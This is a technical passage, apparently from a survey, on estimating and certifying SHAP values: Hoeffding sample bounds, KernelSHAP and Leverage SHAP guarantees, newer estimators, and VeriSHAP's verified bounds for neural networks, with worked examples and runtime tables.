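$$\Pr(\hat\phi-\phi\ge\varepsilon)\le e^{-\lambda m\varepsilon}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(D-\phi)}\big]\Big)^m.$$

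Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the expectation on the right is at most $e^{\lambda^2w^2/8}$. Choosing $\lambda=4\varepsilon/w^2$ makes the bound as small as possible, and the same argument covers errors in the other direction. Together they give

$$\Pr(|\hat\phi-\phi|\ge\varepsilon)\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2/w^2}.$$

If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, each draw lies between −1 and 1, so $w=2$. Setting the right side equal to the failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

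$$m=\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

| Largest error $\varepsilon$ | Draws for one feature, at $\delta=0.05$ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 738 |
| 0.05 | 2,952 |
| 0.01 | 73,778 |
| 0.001 | 7,377,759 |

These numbers are the same for 10 features and for 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. Lowering the failure probability from 5 percent to one in a million also takes only about four times as many. Kolpaczki and colleagues also cite a bound that Maleki and others derived in 2013 from Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance. For a failure probability of one in a million, that bound would require up to $10^6/\varepsilon^2$ draws, while Hoeffding's requires $29/\varepsilon^2$.

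Watson, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation*, give the sample size as $c^2\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ for draws "bounded by a constant $c$". Here $c$ must be the width of the range, so it is 2 for draws between −1 and 1. Using $c=1$ would give a quarter of the necessary draws.

A narrower range of draws gives a tighter bound. In the three-feature example, revealing $x_3=1$ can switch the output from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0, so every draw for feature 3 is 0 or 1 and $w=1$. With 1,000 draws, the estimate is then within 0.043 of the exact value, 5/24, with probability at least 95 percent. If we didn't know that the output can't switch from 1 to 0, we would have to use $w=2$, and the bound would be 0.086. The typical error is about 0.013. Hoeffding's bound is larger because it has to hold for every distribution of draws in the range.

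### The cost of small errors

Sampling is fast when $\varepsilon$ is fixed or shrinks slowly. This is consistent with the hardness proofs, because those proofs require extremely precise values. For example, using SHAP values to count the inputs that a 30-feature classifier accepts requires a precision of about $5\times10^{-10}$. By Hoeffding's bound, sampling takes about $3\times10^{19}$ draws to reach that precision for even one feature, which is far slower than going through all of the classifier's roughly one billion coalitions.

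The same cost appears in a more ordinary setting when many features share a prediction. Suppose 1,000 features have SHAP values that sum to 1, so the average value is 0.001. An error of 0.01 is then useless, since an estimate of 0 for a typical feature would already meet it. To find all 1,000 values to within 0.0001 with 95 percent probability, we divide the failure probability among the features, which gives

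$$m=\frac{2\ln(2\cdot1000/0.05)}{0.0001^2}\approx2\times10^9.$$

If we reveal all the features one after another and run the model after each step, each order gives us a draw for every feature. Sampling still takes about 2 trillion runs, or 25 days at a million runs per second. So although the number of features has little direct effect in the formula, it matters because it affects how small the error must be to be useful.

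Hoeffding's bound can require far more draws than necessary. For example, in baseline SHAP for a classifier whose output can only switch from 0 to 1 as features are revealed, exactly one feature makes the switch in each order. A feature with a SHAP value of 0.001 therefore has a draw of 1 in one order out of 1,000 and 0 in all others. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, shows that about 2.2 million draws are enough, a thousandth of the earlier number. But applying it requires an upper limit on the variance, and users seldom know one before they sample.

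Watson and colleagues reduce the computation with a different assumption. They estimate how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy, and assume that adding one example to a coalition of $k$ others changes the accuracy by at most a constant divided by $k$. Large coalitions then need few samples, and the total number of sampled coalitions grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. Features don't generally have such diminishing returns. For example, with an all-zeros reference, the output of an AND of 30 features doesn't change until the last feature is added.

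Permutation sampling also uses its model runs inefficiently, in that each run informs at most two features, the one just revealed and the next one. Kolpaczki and colleagues avoid this by splitting the Shapley formula into two averages, one over coalitions that contain the feature and one over coalitions that don't. A single coalition value can then update an average for many features at once. For their method, SVARM, they prove that the variance after $T$ coalition values is at most

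$$\frac{2H_n}{T-2n}\big(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2\big),$$

where $H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$ and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are the variances of the coalition values in the two averages. $H_n$ grows like the logarithm of $n$, whereas the corresponding bound for permutation sampling grows in proportion to $n$.

SVARM's error depends on how much the coalition values vary, while permutation sampling's error depends on how much the contributions vary, so the growth rates alone exaggerate the gap between the two methods. In the example with 1,000 features, the contributions have a variance of about 0.001, so permutation sampling has a variance of about $1/T$ per feature, while SVARM's bound can be as high as $7.5/(T-2n)$. Stratified SVARM, a second version of the method, keeps a separate average for each coalition size, which helps when coalitions of the same size have similar values.

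### What the guarantee requires

Hoeffding's bound has two premises. The first is that the model's output has known limits. Predicted probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and a decision tree's output lies within the range of its leaf values. For a house-price model with outputs between 0 and 2 million dollars, the bound requires about 30 million draws for an error of at most 1,000 dollars. Without known limits, no number of draws can guarantee a small error. For example, a model might output 1 million on one input in a million and 0 on the rest. Its average output is 1, but a sample of 1,000 inputs almost always misses that one input and gives an estimate of 0.

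The second premise is that we can draw the missing features from the right distribution. Baseline SHAP requires no such draws, and for interventional SHAP over a dataset we can just pick a row at random. Conditional SHAP is harder because we have to draw the missing features from their distribution given the known ones.

For some distributions, such as the naive Bayes distribution in the spam example, this is easy even though exact conditional SHAP values are intractable. We can sample an email's missing features by using Bayes' rule to compute the probability of spam given the known words, drawing a label with that probability, and then drawing each missing word independently given the label. This takes a few operations per word, so permutation sampling guarantees a small absolute error in polynomial time.

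In the hardness proof for these distributions, an equal split of four numbers gave a SHAP value of about 0.53 instead of 0.50. Telling these two values apart takes about 8,200 draws. With 30 numbers, the difference can be as small as $2\times10^{-10}$, and detecting it would take more than $10^{20}$ draws.

The empirical distribution also makes it easy to sample the missing features. We find the rows that agree with the explained input on the known features and pick one at random. There is always at least one such row if the explained input is in the dataset. Hidden Markov models also allow efficient conditional sampling, through a standard algorithm that passes over the sequence once in each direction. In all these cases, the hard part of the exact problem is summing over the coalitions, and sampling avoids that sum.

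An absolute guarantee can also fail when the conditional samples are hard to draw. For example, suppose a logical formula has $n$ variables, each a fair coin flip. We add a feature $z$, also a fair coin flip, and a feature $y$ that equals 1 only when $z=1$ and the variables satisfy the formula, or when $z=0$ and the variables are all 0. The model returns $z$, and we explain the input in which $y=1$ and everything else is 0.

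If $k$ assignments satisfy the formula, then learning only that $y=1$ leaves $k+1$ equally likely possibilities, $k$ with $z=1$ and one with $z=0$. The expected output is then $k/(k+1)$, which is 0 if the formula has no solution and at least 1/2 if it has one. If there is no solution, $y$ lowers the expected output from 1/2 to 0 in the half of the orders where it comes before $z$ and changes nothing in the other half, so its SHAP value is −1/4. If there is a solution, the orders that start with $y$ raise this SHAP value by at least $1/(2(n+2))$.

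For 100 variables, this difference is at least 0.0049, so an estimate with an error below 0.002 would show whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete question. Fewer than 2 million draws of inputs with $y=1$ would be enough for that accuracy, so the only difficulty is making those draws. Unless NP = RP, no algorithm can guarantee an absolute error $\varepsilon$ for all such distributions in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

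In practice, the conditional distribution is usually unknown, so the draws come from a fitted model of the data. If this model gives every coalition's value to within $\eta$, it adds an error of at most $2\eta$ to each SHAP value, because a SHAP value averages differences between two coalition values. More draws reduce the sampling error but not this error.

### KernelSHAP as a regression

KernelSHAP, the most widely used general estimator, doesn't average contributions. It treats the problem as one of fitting an additive function to the coalition values. Such a function gives each feature a fixed number $\beta_i$ and predicts that a coalition's value is $v(\text{none})$ plus the numbers of its members. KernelSHAP chooses the numbers to minimize

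$$\sum_{0<|S|<n}\frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Big(v(S)-v(\text{none})-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\Big)^2,$$

subject to the condition that all the $\beta_i$ add up to the value of the full coalition minus $v(\text{none})$. With these weights, the best numbers are exactly the Shapley values. Musco and Witter trace this fact to a 1988 paper by Charnes and others, and Lundberg and Lee used it for SHAP in 2017.

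In the three-feature example, all six coalitions in the sum have the same weight, so this is ordinary least squares. Relative to $v(\text{none})=5/8$, the coalitions {1} and {2} have the value 1/8 and the other four have 3/8. No additive function fits all six exactly, and the least-squares fit has coefficients 1/12, 1/12 and 5/24, which are the SHAP values.

The full sum has $2^n-2$ terms, so KernelSHAP samples coalitions at random, favouring very small and very large ones, and solves the regression for those. Each coalition value then affects the estimates for all features. But estimates from a small sample can be badly wrong. If the sample contains only {1} and {3}, the fit gives 1/8 to feature 1 and 3/8 to feature 3, so feature 2 must get −1/8 to satisfy the condition on the sum, which is the wrong sign. Adding the complements {2, 3} and {1, 2} gives 1/16, 1/8 and 3/16, much closer to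 the exact values. Adding the complement of every sampled coalition is called paired sampling, and most implementations now do it.

Errors in a regression are harder to analyse than errors in an average. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that as KernelSHAP samples more coalitions, its errors approach a normal distribution with a known formula for the variances. This is a limit theorem, so it doesn't establish how many coalitions are enough. The regression also takes the value function as given. Sarpong and Commey point out that KernelSHAP by default fills in missing features from a fixed reference, so its results reflect any assumptions about the dependence between features that come with that choice.

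### Leverage SHAP and the parameter γ

Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP changes how KernelSHAP picks coalitions. In a regression, a data point's leverage is the largest share of the sum of squared predictions that the point could account for, over all possible coefficients. Points with high leverage are risky to leave out, and sampling in proportion to leverage is a standard way to solve a large regression from a few of its data points.

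Musco and Witter proved that a coalition of size $s$ has a leverage of exactly $1/\binom{n}{s}$, so we can sample by leverage without going through all $2^n-2$ coalitions. The coalitions of each size have a total leverage of 1, so we pick a size from 1 to $n-1$ with equal probability and then a random coalition of that size. With 30 features, Leverage SHAP picks a coalition of size 1 or 29 about 7 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for KernelSHAP.

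The main theorem is that, for a fixed failure probability $\delta$, a number of coalition values proportional to $n\log n+n/\varepsilon$ is enough to bring the weighted squared misfit within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of its minimum. The required number grows faster as $\delta$ shrinks than it does in Hoeffding's bound, because the second term grows with $1/\delta$ instead of $\log(1/\delta)$.

A nearly optimal fit can still give an inaccurate explanation. To relate the two, Musco and Witter define a parameter $\gamma$ that measures how badly an additive function fits the coalition values. Dividing the total equally among the features leaves an error for each coalition, and the weighted squares of these errors are summed. The best additive function removes a part $E$ of this sum and leaves a remainder $R$, and $\gamma=R/E$. The parameter is 0 if the coalition values are exactly additive,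 and 1 if the best fit removes half of the sum. In the three-feature example, the best fit removes only 12 parts out of 63, so $\gamma=51/12=4.25$.

Writing $\phi$ for the list of all exact SHAP values, $\tilde\phi$ for the estimates and $\|\cdot\|^2$ for a sum of squares, the theorem then implies

$$\|\tilde\phi-\phi\|^2\le\varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2.$$

This is a relative error guarantee for the SHAP values as a whole, though not for each one. It appears to conflict with the impossibility results, but $\gamma$ can be enormous. Consider the hidden-coalition game, in which a single coalition of $s$ players has the value 1 and all others have the value 0, and write $C$ for $\binom{n}{s}$. A member of the coalition has the Shapley value $1/(sC)$ and a non-member has $-1/((n-s)C)$. The squares of these values sum to

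$$\|\phi\|^2=\frac{1}{C^2}\Big(\frac1s+\frac1{n-s}\Big)=\frac{n}{s(n-s)\,C^2}.$$

The total to divide is 0, so the equal division explains nothing, and $E+R$ is just the regression weight of the one nonzero coalition, $1/(C\,s(n-s))$. One of Musco and Witter's lemmas states that when the total is 0, $E=\|\phi\|^2/n$, which here equals $1/(C^2s(n-s))$. Dividing gives $(E+R)/E=C$, and therefore

$$\gamma=\binom{n}{s}-1.$$

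For 20 players and a hidden coalition of 10, $\gamma$ is 184,755. Guaranteeing an overall relative error of 10 percent requires $\varepsilon\gamma=0.01$, which makes $n/\varepsilon$ about 370 million. The game has only about a million coalitions, so the bound is useless here, which agrees with the impossibility results.

Trained models are usually much closer to additive. Musco and Witter computed $\gamma$ for 100 predictions on each of four datasets small enough to evaluate every coalition. The median ranged from 0.14 for a dataset with 4 features to 0.40 for one with 12, and at least three quarters of the predictions on each dataset had a $\gamma$ below 1. When they constructed artificial games with larger values of $\gamma$, the errors of Leverage SHAP and KernelSHAP grew with it, so the dependence on $\gamma$ is not just a weakness of the proof.

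The same theorem also gives an absolute guarantee that doesn't involve $\gamma$. An intermediate step of its proof, before the division by the size of the SHAP values, shows that $\|\tilde\phi-\phi\|^2\le\varepsilon nR$. If all coalition values lie between 0 and 1, even the equal division differs from each of them by at most 1, so summing the regression weights gives $nR\le 2H_{n-1}$, which is 7.9 for 30 features. In the hidden-coalition game with 20 players, $nR$ is about one millionth, so the absolute error is tiny even though the relative error may be large.

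The theorem assumes that the algorithm selects pairs of coalitions independently, but the released code fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance, so the theorem doesn't quite cover it. Musco and Witter expect the guarantee to hold for the code too but haven't proved it.

### A guarantee for KernelSHAP

*A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees that hold at a stated number of samples for KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP and related estimators. Its theorems cover sampling with and without repeated coalitions. Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) and Marzouk and colleagues (2025) had written that KernelSHAP lacked formal guarantees, which was accurate at the time, at least for guarantees of this kind.

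The number of samples in the bound depends on the largest ratio of a coalition's leverage to its sampling probability. For Leverage SHAP, this ratio is $n-1$ for every coalition. For KernelSHAP, it is highest for middle-sized coalitions, which the method samples too rarely relative to their leverage. With 30 features, KernelSHAP's largest ratio is about 59, compared with 29 for Leverage SHAP. With 1,000 features, it is about 3,700, compared with 999. In the worst case, KernelSHAP therefore needs more samples, by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

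KernelSHAP can also have the smaller error, because the error depends on these ratios weighted by how badly the additive function fits each coalition. If the function fits poorly only on coalitions of size 1 or 29, the relevant ratio is about 7.7 for KernelSHAP and still 29 for Leverage SHAP. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that the best sampling distribution depends on the problem.

So the claim that KernelSHAP lacks formal guarantees is no longer true, but a user still can't calculate the error bound for a particular explanation, because the bound contains the misfit $R$, which is a sum over all coalitions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds "cannot be instantiated by the user".

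### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

If an additive function approximates the coalition values well, it is natural to try something more flexible. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit a substitute function $f$ to a sample of coalition values, for example with boosted decision trees, whose Shapley values are easy to compute exactly. Because Shapley values are additive over functions,

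$$\phi(v)=\phi(f)+\phi(v-f).$$

The first part needs no sampling, and the method estimates the second from sampled coalitions. If the coalition values of a house-price model vary by 200,000 dollars but $f$ is always within 2,000 dollars of them, sampling is needed only for the differences.

Using the same coalitions to fit $f$ and to correct it would bias the result, since $f$'s misses are smaller on the data it was fitted to. Witter and colleagues therefore divide the sample into $k$ parts and correct each fitted function using only the part left out of its fit, which makes the estimates unbiased. With $k^2n/(\varepsilon\delta)$ samples, the sum of the estimates' squared errors is at most $\varepsilon$ times a weighted sum of the squared misses over all coalitions. When $f$ is additive and the same sample is used for fitting and correction, the correction is zero and the method reduces to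 Leverage SHAP.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that this idea describes nearly all estimators in use. To a first approximation, each estimator's error is an average over the sampled coalitions. The quantity averaged is the difference between the coalition's value and the value a substitute function gives it, multiplied by a weight. In KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP, the substitute is an additive function, although neither method constructs one for this purpose. In Stratified SVARM, it comes from averages over groups of coalitions. In the unbiased version of KernelSHAP, it is zero, which helps to explain why that version performs worse than the original.

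How an estimator samples coalitions and which substitute it uses therefore determine its leading error. Liu and colleagues prove that the approximation is good once the number of samples is $n$ times a power of $\log n$, far below $2^n$. Their method, EASE, uses some of its samples as a pilot to fit a substitute and choose the sampling probabilities, then draws new coalitions for the estimate itself. The formula for the leading error involves the values of all coalitions, so EASE has to minimize an estimate of that error.

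Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, prove a bound that contains no such unknown. It applies to a simple unbiased estimator. Choose a coalition size $s$ with a probability $q_s$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(n-s)}$, which is a compromise between KernelSHAP's probabilities and Leverage SHAP's equal ones. Then pick a random coalition $S$ of that size, add $v(S)/(q_s s)$ to the score of each member, and subtract $v(S)/(q_s(n-s))$ from the score of each other feature. The average score over $T$ coalitions, plus an equal share of the total, is the estimate. If every coalition value lies between $-C$ and $C$, then

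$$T=\frac{4nD^*C^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac2\delta,\qquad D^*=\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{\sqrt{s(n-s)}}\Big)^2$$

coalition values are enough to keep $\|\hat\phi-\phi\|$, the square root of the sum of squared errors, below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number $D^*$ is always less than $\pi^2$, or about 9.9.

Earlier proofs bounded each feature's error separately and added up the failure probabilities, which introduced an extra factor of $\log n$. Li and colleagues removed it by treating all the errors as a single vector. For outputs between 0 and 1, we can subtract 1/2 from every coalition value without changing the SHAP values, so $C=1/2$. For baseline SHAP with 30 features, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, their bound then requires about 301,000 model runs. Permutation sampling with Hoeffding's bound applied to each feature would need about 4.9 million runs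 to control the same combined error. If we only want every estimate to be within 0.05, permutation sampling needs about 165,000 runs, fewer than the 301,000 required by Li and colleagues' bound.

The full Adalina algorithm adds a substitute function that it updates while it samples. Li and colleagues prove that this lowers the expected squared error without losing the guarantee, and that the algorithm's memory use grows only in proportion to $n$. They also prove that paired sampling reduces the simple estimator's expected squared error whenever the value of a coalition times the value of its complement is positive on average.

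### Bounds that a user can compute

To turn a theorem into an error bar before running an estimator, a user has to know every quantity in it.

| Estimator | What the bound depends on, besides $n$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ | Can a user compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Range of the contributions | Yes |
| SVARM | Range of the coalition values | Yes |
| Unbiased estimator of Li and colleagues | Range of the coalition values | Yes |
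| Leverage SHAP | Misfit of the best additive function, and an unstated constant | No |
| KernelSHAP (Chen and colleagues) | Misfit of the best additive function, and an unstated constant | No |
| Regression-adjusted (Witter and colleagues) | Misfit of the substitute function over all coalitions | Only with a proved limit on the misfit |
| EASE | Values of all coalitions | No |

The computable bounds have to hold for the worst possible model with the same output range, so they often require far more runs than turn out to be necessary. The bounds with unknown quantities explain why KernelSHAP and its successors do better on models that are nearly additive or easy to imitate, but a user can't check from a small sample that a given model is one of them. A substitute function may match the model perfectly on 10,000 held-out coalitions and still miss a hidden one. Missing a single coalition causes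 little absolute error if the coalition is of middling size, but much more if it has only one member. With 1,000 features, a sample of 10,000 coalitions drawn with equal probability for each size contains about ten coalitions of size 1, so it would miss the hidden one 99 percent of the time. The estimate would then miss a Shapley value of 0.001, which is as large as the SHAP value of a typical feature in the earlier example.

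## Guaranteed upper and lower bounds from neural network verification

With access to a neural network's weights, we can prove limits on its output for millions of coalitions at once, including those a sample would miss. David Boetius, Shahaf Bassan and colleagues do this in *Verified SHAP*. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, computes certified bounds, which are lower and upper limits that are certain to contain the exact SHAP value and, given enough time, meet at that value.

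VeriSHAP's main tool comes from neural network verification, which tries to prove statements about every input in some range. A typical statement is that no small change to an image will alter a classifier's output.

### From input ranges to output ranges

Bound propagation starts with a range for each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value. In the simplest version, interval arithmetic, the upper limit of a weighted sum uses the top of the range for inputs with positive weights and the bottom for inputs with negative weights. The lower limit uses the opposite ends.

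As an example, take the network

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-x_3-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t)$. On inputs of 0 and 1, it equals the classifier $(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ OR } x_3$. Let each input range from 0 to 1. The first sum then lies between −2 and 1, so the first neuron's value lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron has the same range, and the output must lie between 0 and 2.

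The true maximum is 1. Interval arithmetic adds two maxima that can't occur together, because the first neuron reaches 1 only if $x_3=0$ and the second only if $x_3=1$. Linear bound propagation reduces this error by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the inputs, so that terms with the same input can partly cancel. For $t$ between −2 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ is at most $(t+2)/3$, so the output is at most $(x_1+x_2+2x_3+1)/3$, which never exceeds 5/3. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, a method of this kind that also handles activations such as tanh and sigmoid. VeriSHAP uses a mix of CROWN and interval arithmetic that requires less computation than CROWN alone.

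### Bounding groups of coalitions

In baseline SHAP, we can allow for a feature being either in or out of the coalition by letting it take any value between its value in the explained input and its reference value. One pass of bound propagation then bounds the network's output for every coalition consistent with the remaining, fixed features. For interventional SHAP, we do this for each background row and average the bounds.

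To bound the SHAP value of feature $i$, VeriSHAP repeats a few steps:

1. Start with a single group that contains all coalitions of the other features.
2. Use bound propagation to find a lower and an upper limit on the contribution of $i$ within each group.
3. Multiply these limits by the group's share of the Shapley weights and add up the results over all groups.
4. Choose the group whose share times the distance between its limits is largest. Split it into the coalitions that contain some further feature and those that don't, and return to step 2.

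The shares have a simple formula. If a group forces $r$ features in and $s-r$ features out, its share is

$$\frac{r!\,(s-r)!}{(s+1)!}.$$

This is the probability that, in a random order, the $r$ features all come before $i$ and the other $s-r$ all come after it. The open features can go anywhere, so the probability doesn't depend on the total number of features.

We can do this by hand for feature 3 of the example network, with the input $(1,1,1)$ and the reference $(0,0,0)$. Its contribution is

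$$f(x_1,x_2,1)-f(x_1,x_2,0)=1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

With $x_1$ and $x_2$ both open, the second term is 0 and the third lies between 0 and 1, so the first bounds on the SHAP value are 0 and 1. Splitting on feature 1 gives two groups, each with a share of 1/2. In the group without feature 1, $x_1+x_2-1$ is at most 0, so both ReLU terms are 0 and the contribution is exactly 1. In the other group, the contribution still lies between 0 and 1. Averaging the bounds for the two groups puts the SHAP value between 1/2 and 1.

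| Groups | Shares | Limits on the contribution | Bounds on the SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coalitions | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Without 1; with 1 | 1/2; 1/2 | 1; 0 to 1 | 1/2 to 1 |
| Without 1; with 1 but not 2; with both | 1/2; 1/6; 1/3 | 1; 1; 0 | 2/3 |

The group without feature 1 does not need a second split, because its upper and lower bounds are already equal. Splitting only the other group gives the exact value, 2/3, using three groups instead of four separate coalitions.

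### When the search can stop early

For a linear model, a feature's contribution is the same in every coalition, and linear bound propagation finds it exactly. The algorithm above therefore stops before the first split.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its input space divides into regions where it behaves like a linear model. If fixing a few features confines a group to one region, both with and without feature $i$, the contribution is constant and the group needs no more splits. Boetius and colleagues describe the condition more loosely, as the contribution being linear within each group, but linearity isn't quite enough for the bounds in step 3. In the example, the contribution in the group with feature 1 is $1-x_2$, which is linear, but its limits remain 0 and 1 until the second split.

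The version of VeriSHAP used in the experiments computes bounds for all features at once. It bounds coalition values instead of contributions, so it can use the same groups for every feature and avoid duplicate work. However, the search no longer stops immediately for a linear model. For the model $2x_1+x_2$ with input $(1,1)$ and reference $(0,0)$, feature 1 always contributes 2, but the coalition values range from 0 to 3, so the first bounds on feature 1's SHAP value are −3 and 3.

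The number of splits a nonlinear network needs depends on how soon the splits settle the groups. The hidden-coalition game is easy for VeriSHAP, though it is hard for estimators that can only query coalition values. With 30 features and a hidden coalition of 15, a single ReLU neuron can represent the game by taking the number of members present, minus the number of outsiders present, minus 14. Once a split excludes a member from a group's coalitions or includes an outsider in them, bound propagation proves that all their values are 0. Each split therefore settles one of the two new groups, and 29 splits give a member's exact SHAP value.

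A majority vote among 31 features is much harder, although two neurons can represent it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(t-15)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-16)$, where $t$ is the number of features present. A feature changes the outcome only if exactly 15 of the other 30 are present. A group that contains such a coalition and still has an open feature also contains a coalition of a different size, so the contribution isn't constant across the group. To reach the exact value, the algorithm must isolate each of the more than 155 million coalitions of 15. By symmetry, each SHAP value is 1/31, but VeriSHAP doesn't check for symmetries.

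In the worst case, every group contains a single coalition, so each feature has $2^{n-1}$ groups. Exact SHAP values for neural networks are #P-hard to compute, so any exact algorithm will probably take exponential time in some cases.

### Running times

Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on an NVIDIA L40S GPU with 48 GB of memory. For tabular data, they computed interventional SHAP values over 100 background rows for ten test inputs per dataset, with a limit of 600 seconds per run. They compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, a program in the standard SHAP software that goes through all coalitions. The table gives median times in seconds. "Within 10%" means that, for every feature, half the distance between the bounds is at most 10% of the network's output.

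| Dataset | Features | Hidden neurons | ExactSHAP | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 64 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German credit | 20 | 8 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | out of memory | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Credit default | 23 | 192 | out of memory | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Automobile | 25 | 64 | out of memory | 81 | 213 | 316 |
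| Steel plates | 27 | 16 | out of memory | 37 | 322 | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 64 | out of memory | 49 | 322 | – |
| Annealing | 38 | 64 | out of memory | 269 | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 64 | out of memory | 13 | – | – |

The exact results go up to 25 features, or about 34 million coalitions. They are less of an advance over enumeration than they appear in the table, because ExactSHAP ran out of memory, not time. Running the automobile network on every coalition and background row takes about 6 trillion multiplications, a small job for such a GPU. In a separate test on four datasets, plain interval arithmetic reached the exact values faster than the tighter linear bounds did, which also suggests that these runs went through nearly all coalitions. A version of ExactSHAP that used less memory might do as well.

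The bounds for 27 or more features are a clearer advance, since enumeration is infeasible for the largest of these datasets. Sonar has 60 features and therefore $2^{60}$ coalitions, more than $10^{18}$. VeriSHAP took 13 seconds to bound its SHAP values to within 10 percent of the output. But if 60 features shared the output equally, each SHAP value would be only 1.7 percent of it, so bounds this wide can't establish the sign of a typical one. In a 400-second run on one Sonar input, half the distance between the bounds fell to 1.13 percent of the output, compared with 28.77 percent using interval arithmetic alone.

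VeriSHAP found no tight bounds for three other datasets: hepatitis C (28 features), lung cancer (56) and online news (58). The lung cancer network has only eight hidden neurons, so network size doesn't explain the failures. In another test, Boetius and colleagues trained mushroom classifiers with between 1 and 32,768 hidden neurons, and the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. They suggest that most of these networks had learned similar decision boundaries and therefore needed similar numbers of splits.

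The type of activation also affects the running time. On the mushroom data, exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network but 670 seconds for a tanh network, which has no linear regions. The tanh network's bounds were within 0.1 percent of the output after 61 seconds, though. The width of the first bounds correlates strongly with the number of groups that the search will need, so a user can often recognize a hopeless case early.

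Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on a network that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They divided an image of a 2 into an 8×8 grid of patches and explained the network's score for the digit 4, with an all-black image as the reference. The 64 patches form about $1.8\times10^{19}$ coalitions, yet VeriSHAP computed the exact SHAP values in 34 seconds. Its bounds already showed a recognizable pattern after 25 seconds.

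This case was easy because the network's output is constant across many coalitions. One reason is that MNIST digits are white on black, so replacing a black patch with a patch from the black reference image changes nothing. VeriSHAP needed 512 rounds of at most 4,096 splits, for a total of at most about 2.1 million. That is roughly the number needed to go through all combinations of 21 patches, which would fit an image in which the digit touches about a third of the grid. The result doesn't show that 64 features are generally manageable. For tests on colour photographs, Boetius and colleagues raised the time limit to two hours.

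### What a certificate is worth

Certified bounds can settle questions that sampling leaves open. If both bounds on a feature's SHAP value are positive, the feature raised the output. If both are zero, that value is zero. If one feature's lower bound exceeds another's upper bound, their ranking is certain. Researchers can also use certified values as a reference for testing estimators.

Sampling takes much less computation than certification when a rough explanation is enough. Suppose a network has 60 features and outputs between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's bound, about 3,700 random feature orders are enough to estimate all 60 baseline SHAP values to within 0.1, with at most a one-in-a-million chance that any of them is further off. That takes about 227,000 runs of the network. A certificate of the same width would only remove that small chance of a larger error. Certification is more useful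 when the values must be precise or a user has to prove that a value is positive or negative.

Bound propagation can also supply the output limits that Hoeffding's bound requires, because one pass with every feature free to vary gives a range that contains the value of every coalition.

Unlike sampling, VeriSHAP needs the network's weights, so an outside auditor who can only submit inputs can't use it. The tested networks are also tiny compared with deployed language models, and larger networks need tighter bound propagation. On three small datasets, Boetius and colleagues traced almost all the slack in the initial bounds on the coalition values to bound propagation, and hardly any to letting features take values between the input and the reference. Advances in verification should therefore directly improve the bounds on SHAP values. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks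 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a regular competition in which developers compare the speed and scalability of their verification tools.

A certificate for a network may also fail to hold for the program that runs it. Computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order of operations. In standard double precision, with rounding down, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ gives 0, while $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour on particular hardware or software. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound these networks' outputs correctly. Rounding differences are usually small in ordinary networks, but an auditor who suspects deliberate manipulation can't rely on a proof that assumes idealized arithmetic.

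### Deterministic bounds for other problems

*Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017) uses a similar method to derive lower and upper bounds for games that divide goods among agents. Agents who compete for the same goods affect one another's contributions most, so the method goes through the possible sets of these competitors and uses the least and most favourable cases for all other agents. When the two bounds are equal, they give the exact Shapley value.

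*Banzhaf Values for Facts in Query Answering* (Abramovich, Deutch and colleagues, 2023) bounds database facts' Banzhaf values, which give all coalitions equal weight. Its algorithm, AdaBan, gradually breaks a logical formula into simpler parts and can stop at any time with valid bounds. Like VeriSHAP, it can take exponential time.

They also show how to turn such bounds into a relative error guarantee. If the exact value lies between 90 and 105, any estimate from 94.5 to 99 is within 10 percent of it. The same calculation works for VeriSHAP whenever both bounds have the same sign and are close enough together. This is consistent with the proofs against efficient relative guarantees, because each certificate covers only one explanation and requires a search that may take a long time or fail.

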